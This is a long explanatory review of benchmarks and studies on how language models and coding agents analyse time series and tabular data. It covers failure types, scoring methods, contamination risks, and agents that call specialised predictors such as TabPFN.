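Part of the advantage of code comes from a limit of 30,000 output tokens, which cut off 26.8% of gpt-oss-120b's direct answers but only 4.2% of its code-only answers. If the model did no better than guessing when cut off, it got about 75% of the direct answers it finished right. A higher limit might not have helped much, since the unfinished questions were probably the hardest and a limit of 40,000 tokens did no better in a trial.

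### Where the answers went wrong

Rechtorík and colleagues had a language model check every answer, right or wrong, for a list of problems. One answer could have several:

| Problem | Direct | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable strategy | 33% | 10% | 9% |
| Suitable strategy, but wrong method or threshold | 7% | 24% | 19% |
| Misunderstood concept | 40% | 32% | 31% |
| Misread result | 40% | 33% | 32% |
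| Too little evidence | 47% | 30% | 25% |

With code, the models chose a suitable kind of analysis far more often, but they often made mistakes in the details. They almost never invented numbers, and coding mistakes spoiled the result in only 3–4% of answers.

The exact rates are uncertain. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, one of the two models under test, and it had the correct answer, which makes faults easier to find in a wrong answer. It matched human labels 90.3% of the time on 36 examples, but some problems are so rare that a judge that always answered "no" would also match often. The two people who labelled the examples agreed only moderately. Still, the shift from bad strategies to bad methods is large enough to be believable.

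### Why the numbers help a model that has code

A model can calculate correctly but answer the wrong question. Suppose the shop's owner asks how fast daily sales are growing. A model that hasn't looked at the numbers might fit a straight line to the 14 days, which shows sales growing by 0.57 items a day, or 4 a week. Comparing each day with the same weekday a week earlier gives an average rise of 1.3 items. The line is too steep because the series starts on a quiet Monday and has a busy Friday and Saturday near the end. A model that can see the two Saturday figures, 51 and 55, has a good chance of noticing the problem.

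One code-only answer in the study failed in a similar way. The task was to describe how the period of a square wave changed, and the model measured the period by counting sign changes. The sign changes stopped halfway through, so the model concluded that the wave had ended. But a wave that continued entirely above zero would also have had no sign changes.

The model can also fall back on the numbers when it doesn't rely on code. In such cases, the combined setup was right 59.3% of the time, while the code-only setup was right 42.0% of the time, which is close to guessing. In one code-only case, the code kept producing syntax errors, and the model assumed that two series were positively correlated.

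Giving a model the numbers as well as code helps on some questions but not others. For gpt-oss-120b, adding the numbers raised accuracy on anomalies from 55.6% to 70.4%, since an odd value is easy to spot in a list. On trends in TSFU it made no difference, because code alone already scored 96.5%. On sudden breaks in a series, the direct setup beat both code alone and code with the numbers.

The code-only model could have printed the series and read it, so the gap partly reflects a tendency to compute before reading the data. An instruction to print or plot the data first might narrow the gap.

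In *T-SMART* (Delgado, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the model chooses from a fixed list of calculations and ordinary software carries them out. Showing the model a plot as well as the results raised accuracy by 10 points on 568 TimeSeriesExam questions. A written description of the plot helped most on questions about repeating patterns and slightly reduced accuracy on questions about noise.

Delgado and colleagues also found that, on questions with numerical answers from another benchmark, MMTS-Bench, Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite scored 29.5 points higher when software computed the answer than when the model worked it out from the numbers. But a fixed list of calculations fails when none of them fits the question. On two other parts of the benchmark, their method scored 48.3% and 32.9%, while *TS-Agent*, whose agent can call tools repeatedly, reports 71% and 97%.

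*Zero-Shot Time-Series Question Answering via Decoupled Perception and Reasoning* (2026) describes a newer method in which the model first forms a hypothesis from the raw numbers alone, then compares it with measurements from tools.

### Questions that need a prediction without saying so

The shop's owner might say: "One of my newer customers is on the basic plan, ordered twice last quarter and has never complained. Should I ring her?" She would not ask for a classification of the column "Left". The customer she means is number 106, whose outcome is unknown, so looking it up returns nothing.

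Filtering the customers and averaging their outcomes gives an answer that depends on the filter. Two of the three basic-plan customers with known outcomes left, which suggests a risk of 67%. Neither of the two customers without complaints left, which suggests 0%. The only other customer with exactly two orders left, which suggests 100%.

A predictor uses the columns together. With these five rows, a decision tree could separate the groups perfectly by number of orders, since customers who placed one or two orders left and those who placed three or more stayed. It would predict that customer 106, who placed two, will leave. But she joined in June 2025, so if the quarter ended that month, two orders may be a good start. A useful answer requires recognising that the request calls for a prediction, training on more than five customers, and correcting for her short membership.

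Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TOPBENCH*, tested nine models on 779 requests of this kind. The 35 tables behind them cover health, finance and everyday decisions. Some requests concern one case, and others ask which of several cases is best, what a change would do, or which rows in a long list deserve attention. The models either read the table as text, shortened if necessary, or worked as agents with Python. In a further test, the prompt named the target column and the type of task and described the other columns. The scores for single cases, where 1 is perfect, were:

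| Model | Text | Agent | Agent with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

DeepSeek trained a predictor in more than 60% of cases, while Qwen3 mostly filtered rows or did simple arithmetic. Across the models, agents that trained a predictor usually chose random forests or logistic regression.

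Answers based on a trained predictor scored higher on average than the rest, but training may not be the cause, because a model may be more likely to train a predictor when the request is easy to understand. The hints are better evidence, because they made Qwen3 use machine-learning software much more often and its score rose by 0.13. Even so, Qwen3 did no better than when it read the table as text, and neither did DeepSeek, which trained predictors frequently.

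An example from Ji and colleagues helps explain this. A 51-year-old non-smoker with a body mass index of 39.7 asks what medical bill to expect, and the actual bill is $9,391. When DeepSeek read the table as text, it found similar people and estimated $9,630 to $10,000. When run as an agent, it fitted a linear regression and predicted $13,500 to $14,000. Training a predictor was the sounder approach, but linear regression was too simple for the data. Qwen3-Thinking, a version of Qwen3 that reasons at length, searched the text row by row for an exact match and never answered.

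The score hardly penalises an error of this size, though it would matter more to a patient. For a number, 60% of the score depends on the error as a share of the column's full range, and the rest on how well the model's stated range fits. The few rows in the example already run from $1,254 to $58,571, so an error of about $4,400 lowers the first part by less than 8%.

Ji and colleagues also gave the correct target and the details of each case to a system that chose among boosted trees, TabPFN and other predictors. It scored 0.76 on single cases, 0.10 more than Gemini scored as an agent. Hints raised Gemini's score by only 0.03, so most of that gap seems to come from weak modelling rather than from misunderstanding the request.

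Comparisons between cases are harder to interpret, because Ji and colleagues chose cases with similar outcomes. In one comparison, the three true medical bills were $1,720, $1,726 and $1,728. No realistic predictor could reliably find the lowest, and hints brought little improvement on this task. The tables also come from Kaggle, so the models may have seen them in training.

### States and incidents in AgentFuel

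Some questions depend on the order of events. Suppose a visitor to the shop's website views two products, adds one to the cart, views two more, pays, and then views another. The visitor viewed five products, but only two while the cart had something in it. To get this right, a program has to go through the events in order and keep track of whether the cart is empty.

In *Generating Expressive and Customizable Evals for Timeseries Data Analysis Agents with AgentFuel*, Maddi, Naval and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such questions. They generated artificial data for an online shop, industrial sensors and a phone network, and wrote 24 questions for each. Half of each set required only simple counts or averages. For the shop and sensor data, the other half depended on states, and for the phone data, on one simulated network failure.

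The agents tested were Databricks Genie, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst, Nao with GPT-4.1, and PandasAI with three models: o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent answered every question three times. On average, the agents were right on 73% of the simple questions, 34% of those involving states and 10% of those about the incident.

Comparing 10% with 73% exaggerates the effect of the incident, because the phone data were harder in general. The agents' overall accuracy on the phone data was 21%. Since half the questions were about the incident, accuracy on the other half must have been about 32%. That is still about three times the accuracy on the incident questions, but there were only 12 of those, all about one failure.

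On the question about views with a full cart, most agents wrote a query that ignored when products entered the cart, so their counts were too high. For the incident, they assumed a time window or applied one threshold to all equipment instead of comparing each device with its own past. At the shop, 45 sales would be unusual on a Monday but ordinary on a Saturday.

Some wrong answers may come from unclear questions. For example, one question is about the average time between viewing an item and adding it to the cart. If a customer views the item three times before adding it, the answer depends on which view counts. A business can define such terms in advance for the products being tested, but Maddi and colleagues used the recommended default setup.

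PandasAI did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older and smaller o4-mini. With only 72 questions, this could be due to chance or to how PandasAI uses the model. An experiment with automatically improved prompts also suggests that some errors were not failures of analysis. The best prompt for o4-mini mainly told it to reply with a single number or short text, and accuracy on incident questions rose by 25%. Maddi and most of the co-authors appear to work with Rockfish Data, which sells AgentFuel, so they benefit if existing tests seem inadequate. But their keyword count does suggest a gap, since 92–96% of the questions in three widely used database benchmarks didn't require tracking states.

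### Context and events in TemporalBench

Weng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *TemporalBench*, added text about the situation behind a series. Their 2,775 tasks use 191 series from retail, energy, hospital care and laboratory devices. For the shop, equivalent questions would be whether sales have become more variable, whether they will next week, whether rainy Saturdays sell less than dry ones, and what will happen if the street closes. GPT-4o, answering directly without an agent framework, got these shares of the multiple-choice questions right:

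| Task | Retail | Energy | Hospital | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the past | 63.6% | 67.5% | 46.8% | 13.3% |
| Predict from numbers alone | 52.3% | 20.7% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| Explain the past using context | 2.9% | 34.8% | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Predict given an event | 13.6% | 36.0% | 29.8% | 26.0% |

Weng and colleagues conclude that models struggle to connect a series with its context. But a score of 2.9% on multiple-choice questions is far below what random answers would normally get, which suggests a systematic mismatch with the answer key. One possible cause is that the scoring leaves out every question whose correct answer is "uncertain". Choosing "uncertain" therefore never earns a point, which can lower the score of a cautious model that chooses it often.

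The results for agent frameworks, which wrap the same GPT-4o in extra steps and roles, are just as odd. When predicting from numbers alone, CAMEL scored 0.8% in retail and 66.0% on the laboratory series. This gap could come from a strong preference for one answer that was usually right on the laboratory series and wrong in retail. TimeSeriesScientist, an agent built for time series, had the same accuracy with and without the event in three of the four fields, as would happen if it ignored the event.

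TemporalBench is therefore weak evidence about how well models reason from context, but it does show that an agent framework doesn't reliably improve a model's answers. Extra statistics and plots also had mixed effects. Together they raised one agent's accuracy on laboratory predictions from 46.0% to 52.7%, but lowered it in retail from 12.1% to 5.3%.

### Real data and newer models

Code has an advantage on artificial series because a short program generated the answer and another can often recover it. In *TimeThink* (2026), an agent with Python, built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 83.7 on the simplest artificial questions but 25.8 on a real-world benchmark. The TimeThink model, which was trained to read series without tools, scored 72.8 and 35.5 respectively. High accuracy on TimeSeriesExam therefore does not guarantee that an agent can explain a fault in a real machine.

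*TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the exam format to real heart recordings, hospital monitor readings, share prices and weather data. A language model writes the question templates as code, at about $0.09 for each usable template. All six models tested averaged below 55%. The process discards any template on which weaker models beat stronger ones, which removes faulty questions but could also hide a real weakness of the stronger models.

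Interpreting a series is also easier than acting on it. When gpt-oss-120b read the series as text on another benchmark, TSRBench, it scored 64.6% on recognising patterns and 32.4% on making decisions, according to *Twice Upon a Time* (2026).

The models in these studies are well behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. TemporalBench's main results use GPT-4o, from 2024, and the newest model in AgentFuel dates from February 2026. Newer models may well misread fewer results and choose better methods than the coding agents Rechtorík and colleagues tested.

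We can't tell how much has changed by comparing scores from different papers. Cai and colleagues reported 79% on TimeSeriesExam for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, while Delgado and colleagues cite 30% for the newer Gemini 2.5 given the data as text and 49% given plots. Differences in setup must affect these scores more than the model's age does.

Running the same test on Fable 5.2 would be cheap. If it wrote as much per question as gpt-oss-120b did with both numbers and code, it would produce 3.5 million output tokens over all 746 questions. Those would cost about $140 at its list price, and the input would be extra.

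## Agents given a whole analysis or modelling job

An exam question about a time series specifies what the agent has to find out. A shop owner is more likely to hand over a folder of spreadsheets and ask which subscribers to call this week. The agent then has to choose the data and the method, check its own work and decide when it has finished.

An agent's score depends on its tools, instructions and time limit as well as its model. In *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of data-science work, three models scored 2–11% higher when they could see the charts their code produced, although some of these gains may be due to chance.

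Grading is harder too, because careful analysts can disagree. One may count a subscriber as lost when they cancel and another after three months without an order, so the two will produce different lists of customers to call. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* that a data-science task rarely has one correct approach. Benchmark makers can word a question so precisely that it has only one correct answer, score predictions against outcomes the agent couldn't see, or have judges assess the work.

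An early misreading of the files also affects every later step. *Walk Before You Run* (Yuan, Ranka and colleagues) uses a workbook from a vitamin D study that contains repeated skin measurements for each participant, taken in sets of three in summer and winter. An agent that treated every reading as a separate person would greatly overstate the sample size and the statistical significance of its results. Zhou and colleagues call this kind of mistake a silent failure because the code still runs without an error message.

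Yuan and colleagues propose that the system first write a description of the tables, columns and links it infers from the workbook, so that someone who knows the data can correct it. Giving agents such a description often improved their later answers, provided they used it.

### Eighty questions, five attempts each

Artificial Analysis, the company behind the Intelligence Index, released a test of this kind of work in August 2026 and described it in *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026). The test has 80 questions from 14 business and scientific domains, including health spending, commodity trade, river and weather data, government budgets and project schedules. Some require the agent to find the right source or to filter and total rows. Others involve ratios, trends and sensitivities, or financial models of profit, cash flow and company value.

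The two public examples in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* are about California's spending on Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The agent receives one archive for 1997–2001 and another for 2024. The 2024 archive has a separate file for the children's programme, so the agent has to work out whether a question also covers that spending.

Every model works through the same open-source software and can run code, fetch web pages, view images and submit an answer. A numerical comparison and a language-model judge mark each answer right or wrong against a reference answer that the agent never sees. Artificial Analysis keeps the questions private. At launch it ran 26 models five times on each question, for 10,400 graded attempts.

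These are mainly computed answers, so a high score is evidence of careful work with documents and spreadsheets rather than of accurate prediction.

### Right once or right every time

The benchmark has three scores. Pass@1 is the average share of attempts that are correct, pass@5 is the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts, and pass^5 is the share solved on all five. Artificial Analysis ranks models by pass^5, arguing that someone has to check the work of an agent that is only sometimes right, which takes effort the agent was supposed to save.

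If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task and its attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 90%. Its pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, is above 99.99%. Its pass^5, the chance that all five succeed, is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

Agents' success rates vary widely between tasks. At launch, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass@1, at 66%. If it had a 66% chance of solving each task, its pass^5 would have been about 13%, but it was 50%. The model must therefore have solved many tasks nearly every time and almost always failed many others.

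Claude Opus 5 led on pass^5 with 54%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 50% and Claude Fable 5 with 49%. First and third place are only four tasks apart, too few to rank the models with confidence. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way as an estimate of how a model would do on similar questions.

Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were both 64% accurate on a single attempt. But Opus solved 43 tasks every time, while Gemini solved only 33 every time and another 32 on some runs but not others. A firm that ran Gemini several times would often see that the answers differed and know to check them. Repeating the job would not reveal a mistake that a more consistent model made on every run.

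By 3 December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had raised the best pass^5 to 62.5%, or 50 tasks. Other models led on the other scores that Artificial Analysis lists: Inkling 2 Small on pass@1, with 71.3%, and Inkling 2 Mini on pass@5, with 91.3%. Astra was outside the top three on pass@1, so it scored at most 70.5% there. It therefore succeeded in at most about one in five attempts at the 30 tasks it didn't always solve.

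Extra reasoning made little difference to Astra's score, which ranged from 61.3% to 62.5% across its three listed settings. More expensive models were not reliably better at launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro both had a pass^5 of 20%, but Sonnet cost $1.34 per task and MiMo cost $0.05.

### Where the attempts went wrong

Artificial Analysis sorted 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models into seven types of failure, and an attempt could fall under more than one type. The most common type, found in 57% of the attempts, was a wrong early hypothesis, in which the agent settled on a source or an interpretation near the start and defended it to the end.

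Other weaknesses varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro made mistakes in modelling, scaling or adding up in 51% of its failures and skipped checks in 39%. Grok 4.5 misread specialist terms in only 23% of its failures, against a median of 38% for the ten models. But it overrode evidence in the documents with its own assumptions in 54%, against a median of 43%.

The labels overlap, so the 57% can't be read as the share of failures that a wrong hypothesis caused. The figure also covers only failed attempts. Agents may commit to an interpretation just as early when they succeed, in which case the problem is which interpretation they choose, not how quickly they choose it. Either way, asking an agent to state how it interprets the files before it calculates would give the user a chance to catch the mistake.

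### Modelling tasks from Kaggle

*DSBench* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combines analysis questions with tasks that require a predictive model. The 466 analysis questions come from ModelOff, a contest in solving business problems with Excel, and a language model decides whether each answer means the same as the official one. The best agent in 2024 answered 34.12% correctly. Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent later reached 89.9%, compared with 64.1% for people.

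Other routine tests have also become easy. Plotly's *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis* reports that no model earned an A on the company's exam until July 2026, and by November four had passed all 43 items. Plotly sells software for AI data analysis, so it benefits from reporting progress. But scores on AA-AnalystAgent, which was harder to begin with, have also improved steadily.

The modelling half of DSBench has 74 competitions from Kaggle. The agent receives labelled training rows, builds a model and submits predictions for the test rows. Since each competition has its own measure of accuracy, Jing and colleagues convert the results to a common scale:

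score on one competition = max((p − b) / (g − b), 0)

Here p is the agent's result, b is the baseline result and g is the best known result. If the baseline is 70% accurate, the best known entry 90% and the agent 80%, the agent scores 0.5. If the agent is 65% accurate, which is below the baseline, it scores 0. The best average in 2024 was 34.74%, about a third of the way from the baseline to the best known result.

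This scale is useful because it has a fixed point at each end, but the test answers aren't secret. Kaggle doesn't release the answers to its own test sets, so DSBench took a fifth of each competition's training rows for testing, and Kaggle users can download those rows with their labels. An agent with web access could find the answers, and they may be in a model's training data.

The new split may also be easier than the original. In one bicycle rental competition, Kaggle gave entrants data for the first 19 days of each month and asked them to predict rentals for the rest. If DSBench's software picked test rows at random, an agent could estimate a missing hour from the hours on either side of it.

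*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) guards more carefully against contamination. It uses four recent competitions, including one on bank customers who leave and one on forecasting shop footfall in the German city of Würzburg. Agents have no internet access, the labels are outside their workspace, and every model's stated knowledge cutoff is earlier than the first competition, which opened in late October 2025. However, those cutoffs cover only the first stage of training, and five of the ten models came out in December 2025, so their later training could have included some competition material.

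Each agent had 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds to read the task, train a model and write a valid file of predictions. Pinchuk took the median of the first five successful runs in each setting, then rescaled the results so that the best agent scored 1 and the worst 0. MiniMax-M2.1 came first overall.

Because of the rescaling, this ranking does not show whether any of the agents did well. Rescaling stretches even small gaps to fill the range from 0 to 1, and in one competition many of the agents' typical errors at the longest time limit were within a few ten-thousandths of 0.0562. The benchmark has no specialised model or classical baseline for comparison, though a single run of CatBoost with default settings would have provided a reference point.

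More time didn't reliably help. Results held steady or improved at both increases in the time limit in only 23 of 40 combinations of model and competition. The 1,200-second instructions also steered agents towards XGBoost, so the effect of time is mixed up with the effect of that advice.

The results also varied from run to run. When GLM 4.7 Flash forecast footfall with the longest limit, the middle half of its errors ranged from 0.070 to 0.222, while the leader's median error was 0.065. A single run could therefore produce an error close to the leader's median or more than three times as large.

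### Finding a pattern hidden in the table

Competition entrants are told which column to predict, but analysts often get a vaguer request, such as finding out what drives sales. Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026), in *SLEUTHBENCH*, test how agents handle such requests by planting a pattern in a public table and asking the agent to find it. The answer depends on the planted pattern, so remembering the original table isn't enough.

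For one type of question, software changes the target so that it peaks at a middling value of some column and falls on either side. A separate program then checks that the pattern is visible. It sorts the rows into five equal groups by that column and confirms that the target's average rises and then falls across the groups, and that the planted peak lies in the group with the highest average. The agent must name the column and locate the peak to within 5%.

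The benchmark has 17 question types and six tables of 1,000 rows. Some questions are about faults in the data, such as a category that really means "missing". Others are about how columns affect the target. A scoring guide for each question type defines what counts as correct, and a language model helps grade answers that need interpretation.

Six models with access to Python correctly answered 83.8% of the questions about data faults but only 41.9% of the questions about effects. On the effects questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 18.8%. The models averaged 51.0% when an effects question used statistical terms and 32.8% when it described the same problem in business language.

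Jia and colleagues then gave the agents ready-made summaries of each table, including the output of an Explainable Boosting Machine, a statistical model that estimates a separate curve for each column and the joint effects of some pairs of columns. Accuracy on effects rose from 41.9% to 68.0%, while accuracy on data faults hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Sol, already the strongest, gained only 6 points.

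The agents already had Python and could have fitted a model themselves, so many of their failures seem to come from not looking in the right place. But the experiment probably overstates how much this tool would help in general, because the planted effects involve one column or a pair of columns, the kind of effect an Explainable Boosting Machine can represent. Most of the team also work with the company Intelligible, and one of them, Rich Caruana, helped to develop this type of model.

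### Marks for reasoning and code

In *DSAEval*, agents write reports that have no single correct answer. It has 641 problems on 285 datasets, most of them tables, and includes time-series work such as forecasting wind power and border crossings. The problems come from textbooks and popular Kaggle notebooks. GPT-5 and Grok-4 turned this material into questions with reference answers, and human experts helped reject nearly three-quarters of the candidate questions.

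Two language models mark each submission out of 10 for its reasoning (30%), code (30%) and result (40%). The best of 13 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 8.16. Scores were lowest on prediction and forecasting tasks, which averaged 6.03.

It is hard to tell from that figure how accurate the forecasts were. A submission with full marks for reasoning and code but none for its result would still score 6.0. The judges also compare the result with a reference that a language model derived from someone's notebook, and that notebook's forecast may have been poor.

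The judges agreed well with people. Three doctoral students marked all 641 submissions by Gemini 3 Pro, and on average the judges' overall marks differed from theirs by only 0.36. This is evidence that the marks reflect what a reader would think of the work, but not that they reflect how accurate a forecast was.

The benchmarks differ most in whether they compare agents with anything else:

| Test | What earns a good score | Comparison besides other agents |
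|---|---|---|
| AA-AnalystAgent | The correct answer on all five attempts | None |
| DSBench, analysis | The official answer, according to a language model | Human score |
| DSBench, modelling | Accurate predictions for held-out rows | A baseline and the best known result |
| TML-bench | Accurate predictions for hidden labels | None |
| SleuthBench | The planted pattern | None, though one setup supplies a fitted model's output |
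| DSAEval | High marks from two language-model judges | None |

### Agents that leave the prediction to other models

Opus 4.6 predicted badly from wide tables when it had to read the numbers itself. This weakness matters much less for an agent, which can run TabPFN on the customer table or pass the sales file to Chronos-2 instead.

The agent still has to add something, because otherwise the owner could run TabPFN directly. It might improve the specialised model, supply useful columns, or adjust a forecast to account for events that aren't in the data.

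In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning*, Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues (2026) divided each tabular model into parts, such as data preparation, network design and training, and asked an agent to write alternative code for each part. An ordinary search program then tried combinations of the model's usual settings and the new code on each dataset.

The agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, did this once per type of model, for about $10, and never saw the datasets. On 45 datasets, the new options improved results by 0.6% on average. The researchers also ran the models on a reduced version of TabArena with one split per dataset. The Elo ratings after tuning and ensembling were:

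| Model | Original options | With the agent's options |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 1295 | 1421 |
| TabM | 1414 | 1497 |
| RealMLP | 1502 | 1557 |
| TabICLv2 | 1573 | 1612 |
| LightGBM | 1402 | 1409 |

The weakest model, which had the most room to improve, gained the most. Its gain of about 125 points corresponds to beating the original version on 67% of datasets. Without ensembling, that gain fell to 79 points and LightGBM lost 53, probably because the search had too many options for 200 tries. AutoGluon's strongest setting scored 1669, still ahead of all five.

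The agent's options helped partly because they produced models whose mistakes were less alike, so averaging the models' predictions cancelled out more of the error. This is good evidence that an agent can help build better predictors, but weaker evidence about how well an agent would analyse a table alone, because an ordinary program ran the search and chose the winners.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen* that an agent with knowledge of the business should propose columns, and a tabular foundation model should determine which ones matter. For the shop, the agent might suggest complaints per order. But their experiment only simulates the agent. The researchers added the combinations of columns that determined the answer, so the result applies to an agent that always proposes the right columns.

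### Correcting a forecast for holidays

*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the travel company Trip.com tried on real ticket sales. The "last mile" is the stage when planners change a statistical forecast before they act on it. TimesFM produces the forecast, and the agent looks up holidays and past sales. The agent can scale, shift or cap the forecast over a range of dates, or replace the values for particular days. It has to record its evidence for each change, and it can't alter the original forecast or the sales history.

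The main test covers one Chinese air route over 126 days, from 31 December 2025 to 5 May 2026. The comparison includes TimesFM alone and Prophet, an older program that fits trends, seasons and holidays. The table gives the average error in rescaled ticket sales. The figures for other days follow from the rest:

| Period | Days | TimesFM alone | Prophet | Agent editing TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
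| New Year | 3 | 304 | 241 | 28 |
| Spring Festival | 9 | 743 | 509 | 89 |
| Qingming Festival | 3 | 324 | 199 | 169 |
| Labour Day | 5 | 516 | 188 | 59 |
| Other days | 106 | 204 | 153 | 205 |
| Whole period | 126 | 260 | 183 | 186 |

The agent did far better than Prophet on holidays, when a planner most needs help. On other days it left TimesFM's forecast almost unchanged, and so did about a third worse than Prophet. Over the whole period, the two were about equal. An agent that edited Prophet's forecast instead might have done better than both.

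The recorded changes show that, for the Spring Festival, the agent took the sales on the matching days of the 2025 lunar calendar and adjusted them for the general level of demand. For New Year, it multiplied the forecast by 0.60, because sales on 1 January 2025 had been about 60% of those on the next working day. These steps are sensible, but a short program could carry them out every year without a language model.

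Liao and colleagues don't compare the agent with such a program, or with a forecasting model that accepts a holiday calendar as a covariate. Prophet had holiday information, but TimesFM did not. The test also includes no events that nobody can list in advance, such as a sudden airport closure, where the agent would have a clearer advantage.

The system can also save lessons from past errors. The lessons reduced the average error from 93 to 60 in one week and raised it slightly, from 172 to 176, in another. Two weeks are too few to tell whether they help.

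Evidence from daily operations is even scarcer. The Trip.com study uses real sales but tests on past dates, so it doesn't show whether planners made better decisions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work tasks at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That result concerns office work in general, but it is a reason not to assume that high benchmark scores carry over to a firm's own reports.

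### Known solutions and missing comparisons

Access to tools gives an agent a new way to look up an answer it was supposed to work out. An agent that forecasts last month's sales with a web browser might find the published figures. For a well-known Kaggle competition, it might find the winning notebook or remember it from training. It could then copy the notebook's choice of which columns to combine and which model to use, without reciting any rows of the data. *DSAEval* acknowledges this risk for its own Kaggle material.

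Using known methods is part of an analyst's job, but if an agent scores well on a benchmark because it already knows which model works best on a particular public table, its score will overstate how well it handles the shop's data.

Each of the main safeguards has a limitation. TML-bench relies on dates and gives agents no internet access, so it can't test whether they do useful research. SleuthBench changes the data, but column names can still suggest plausible answers. AA-AnalystAgent keeps its questions private and allows web access. That approach suits questions whose answers must be computed, but it wouldn't be safe for forecasts of past events.

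Sergazinov and colleagues say that their design rules out leakage because the agent never sees the data. This does prevent leakage of the rows, but the agent learned from papers that tested techniques on many of the same public datasets, so it may already know what tends to work on them. Human designers have the same advantage, so this matters less when comparing the agent's options with theirs than when predicting gains on private data.

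An agent also can't benefit from TabPFN unless it recognises that the task requires a predictor, and Ji and colleagues found that some models filter rows instead of making predictions. DSBench and TML-bench don't reveal this weakness, because their instructions state that predictions are required.

Few tests compare an agent with the specialised model it could call. Sergazinov and colleagues ran a related comparison on four datasets. Their agent edited a simple neural network for 50 rounds, keeping each change that improved the validation score. It finished 0.1% behind an ordinary search over the standard settings and cost $20–50 per dataset. Four datasets and one type of model are a small sample, but they show that an agent can complete a whole modelling job smoothly without improving on an older method.

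The shop could make the missing comparison when it scores its own predictions at the end of a quarter. It would run the agent five times with TabPFN among its tools, run TabPFN once from a fixed script, and run AutoGluon with the same time limit as the agent. If the agent's predictions are no better than the script's, the agent's value is that it saves the owner from writing the script.
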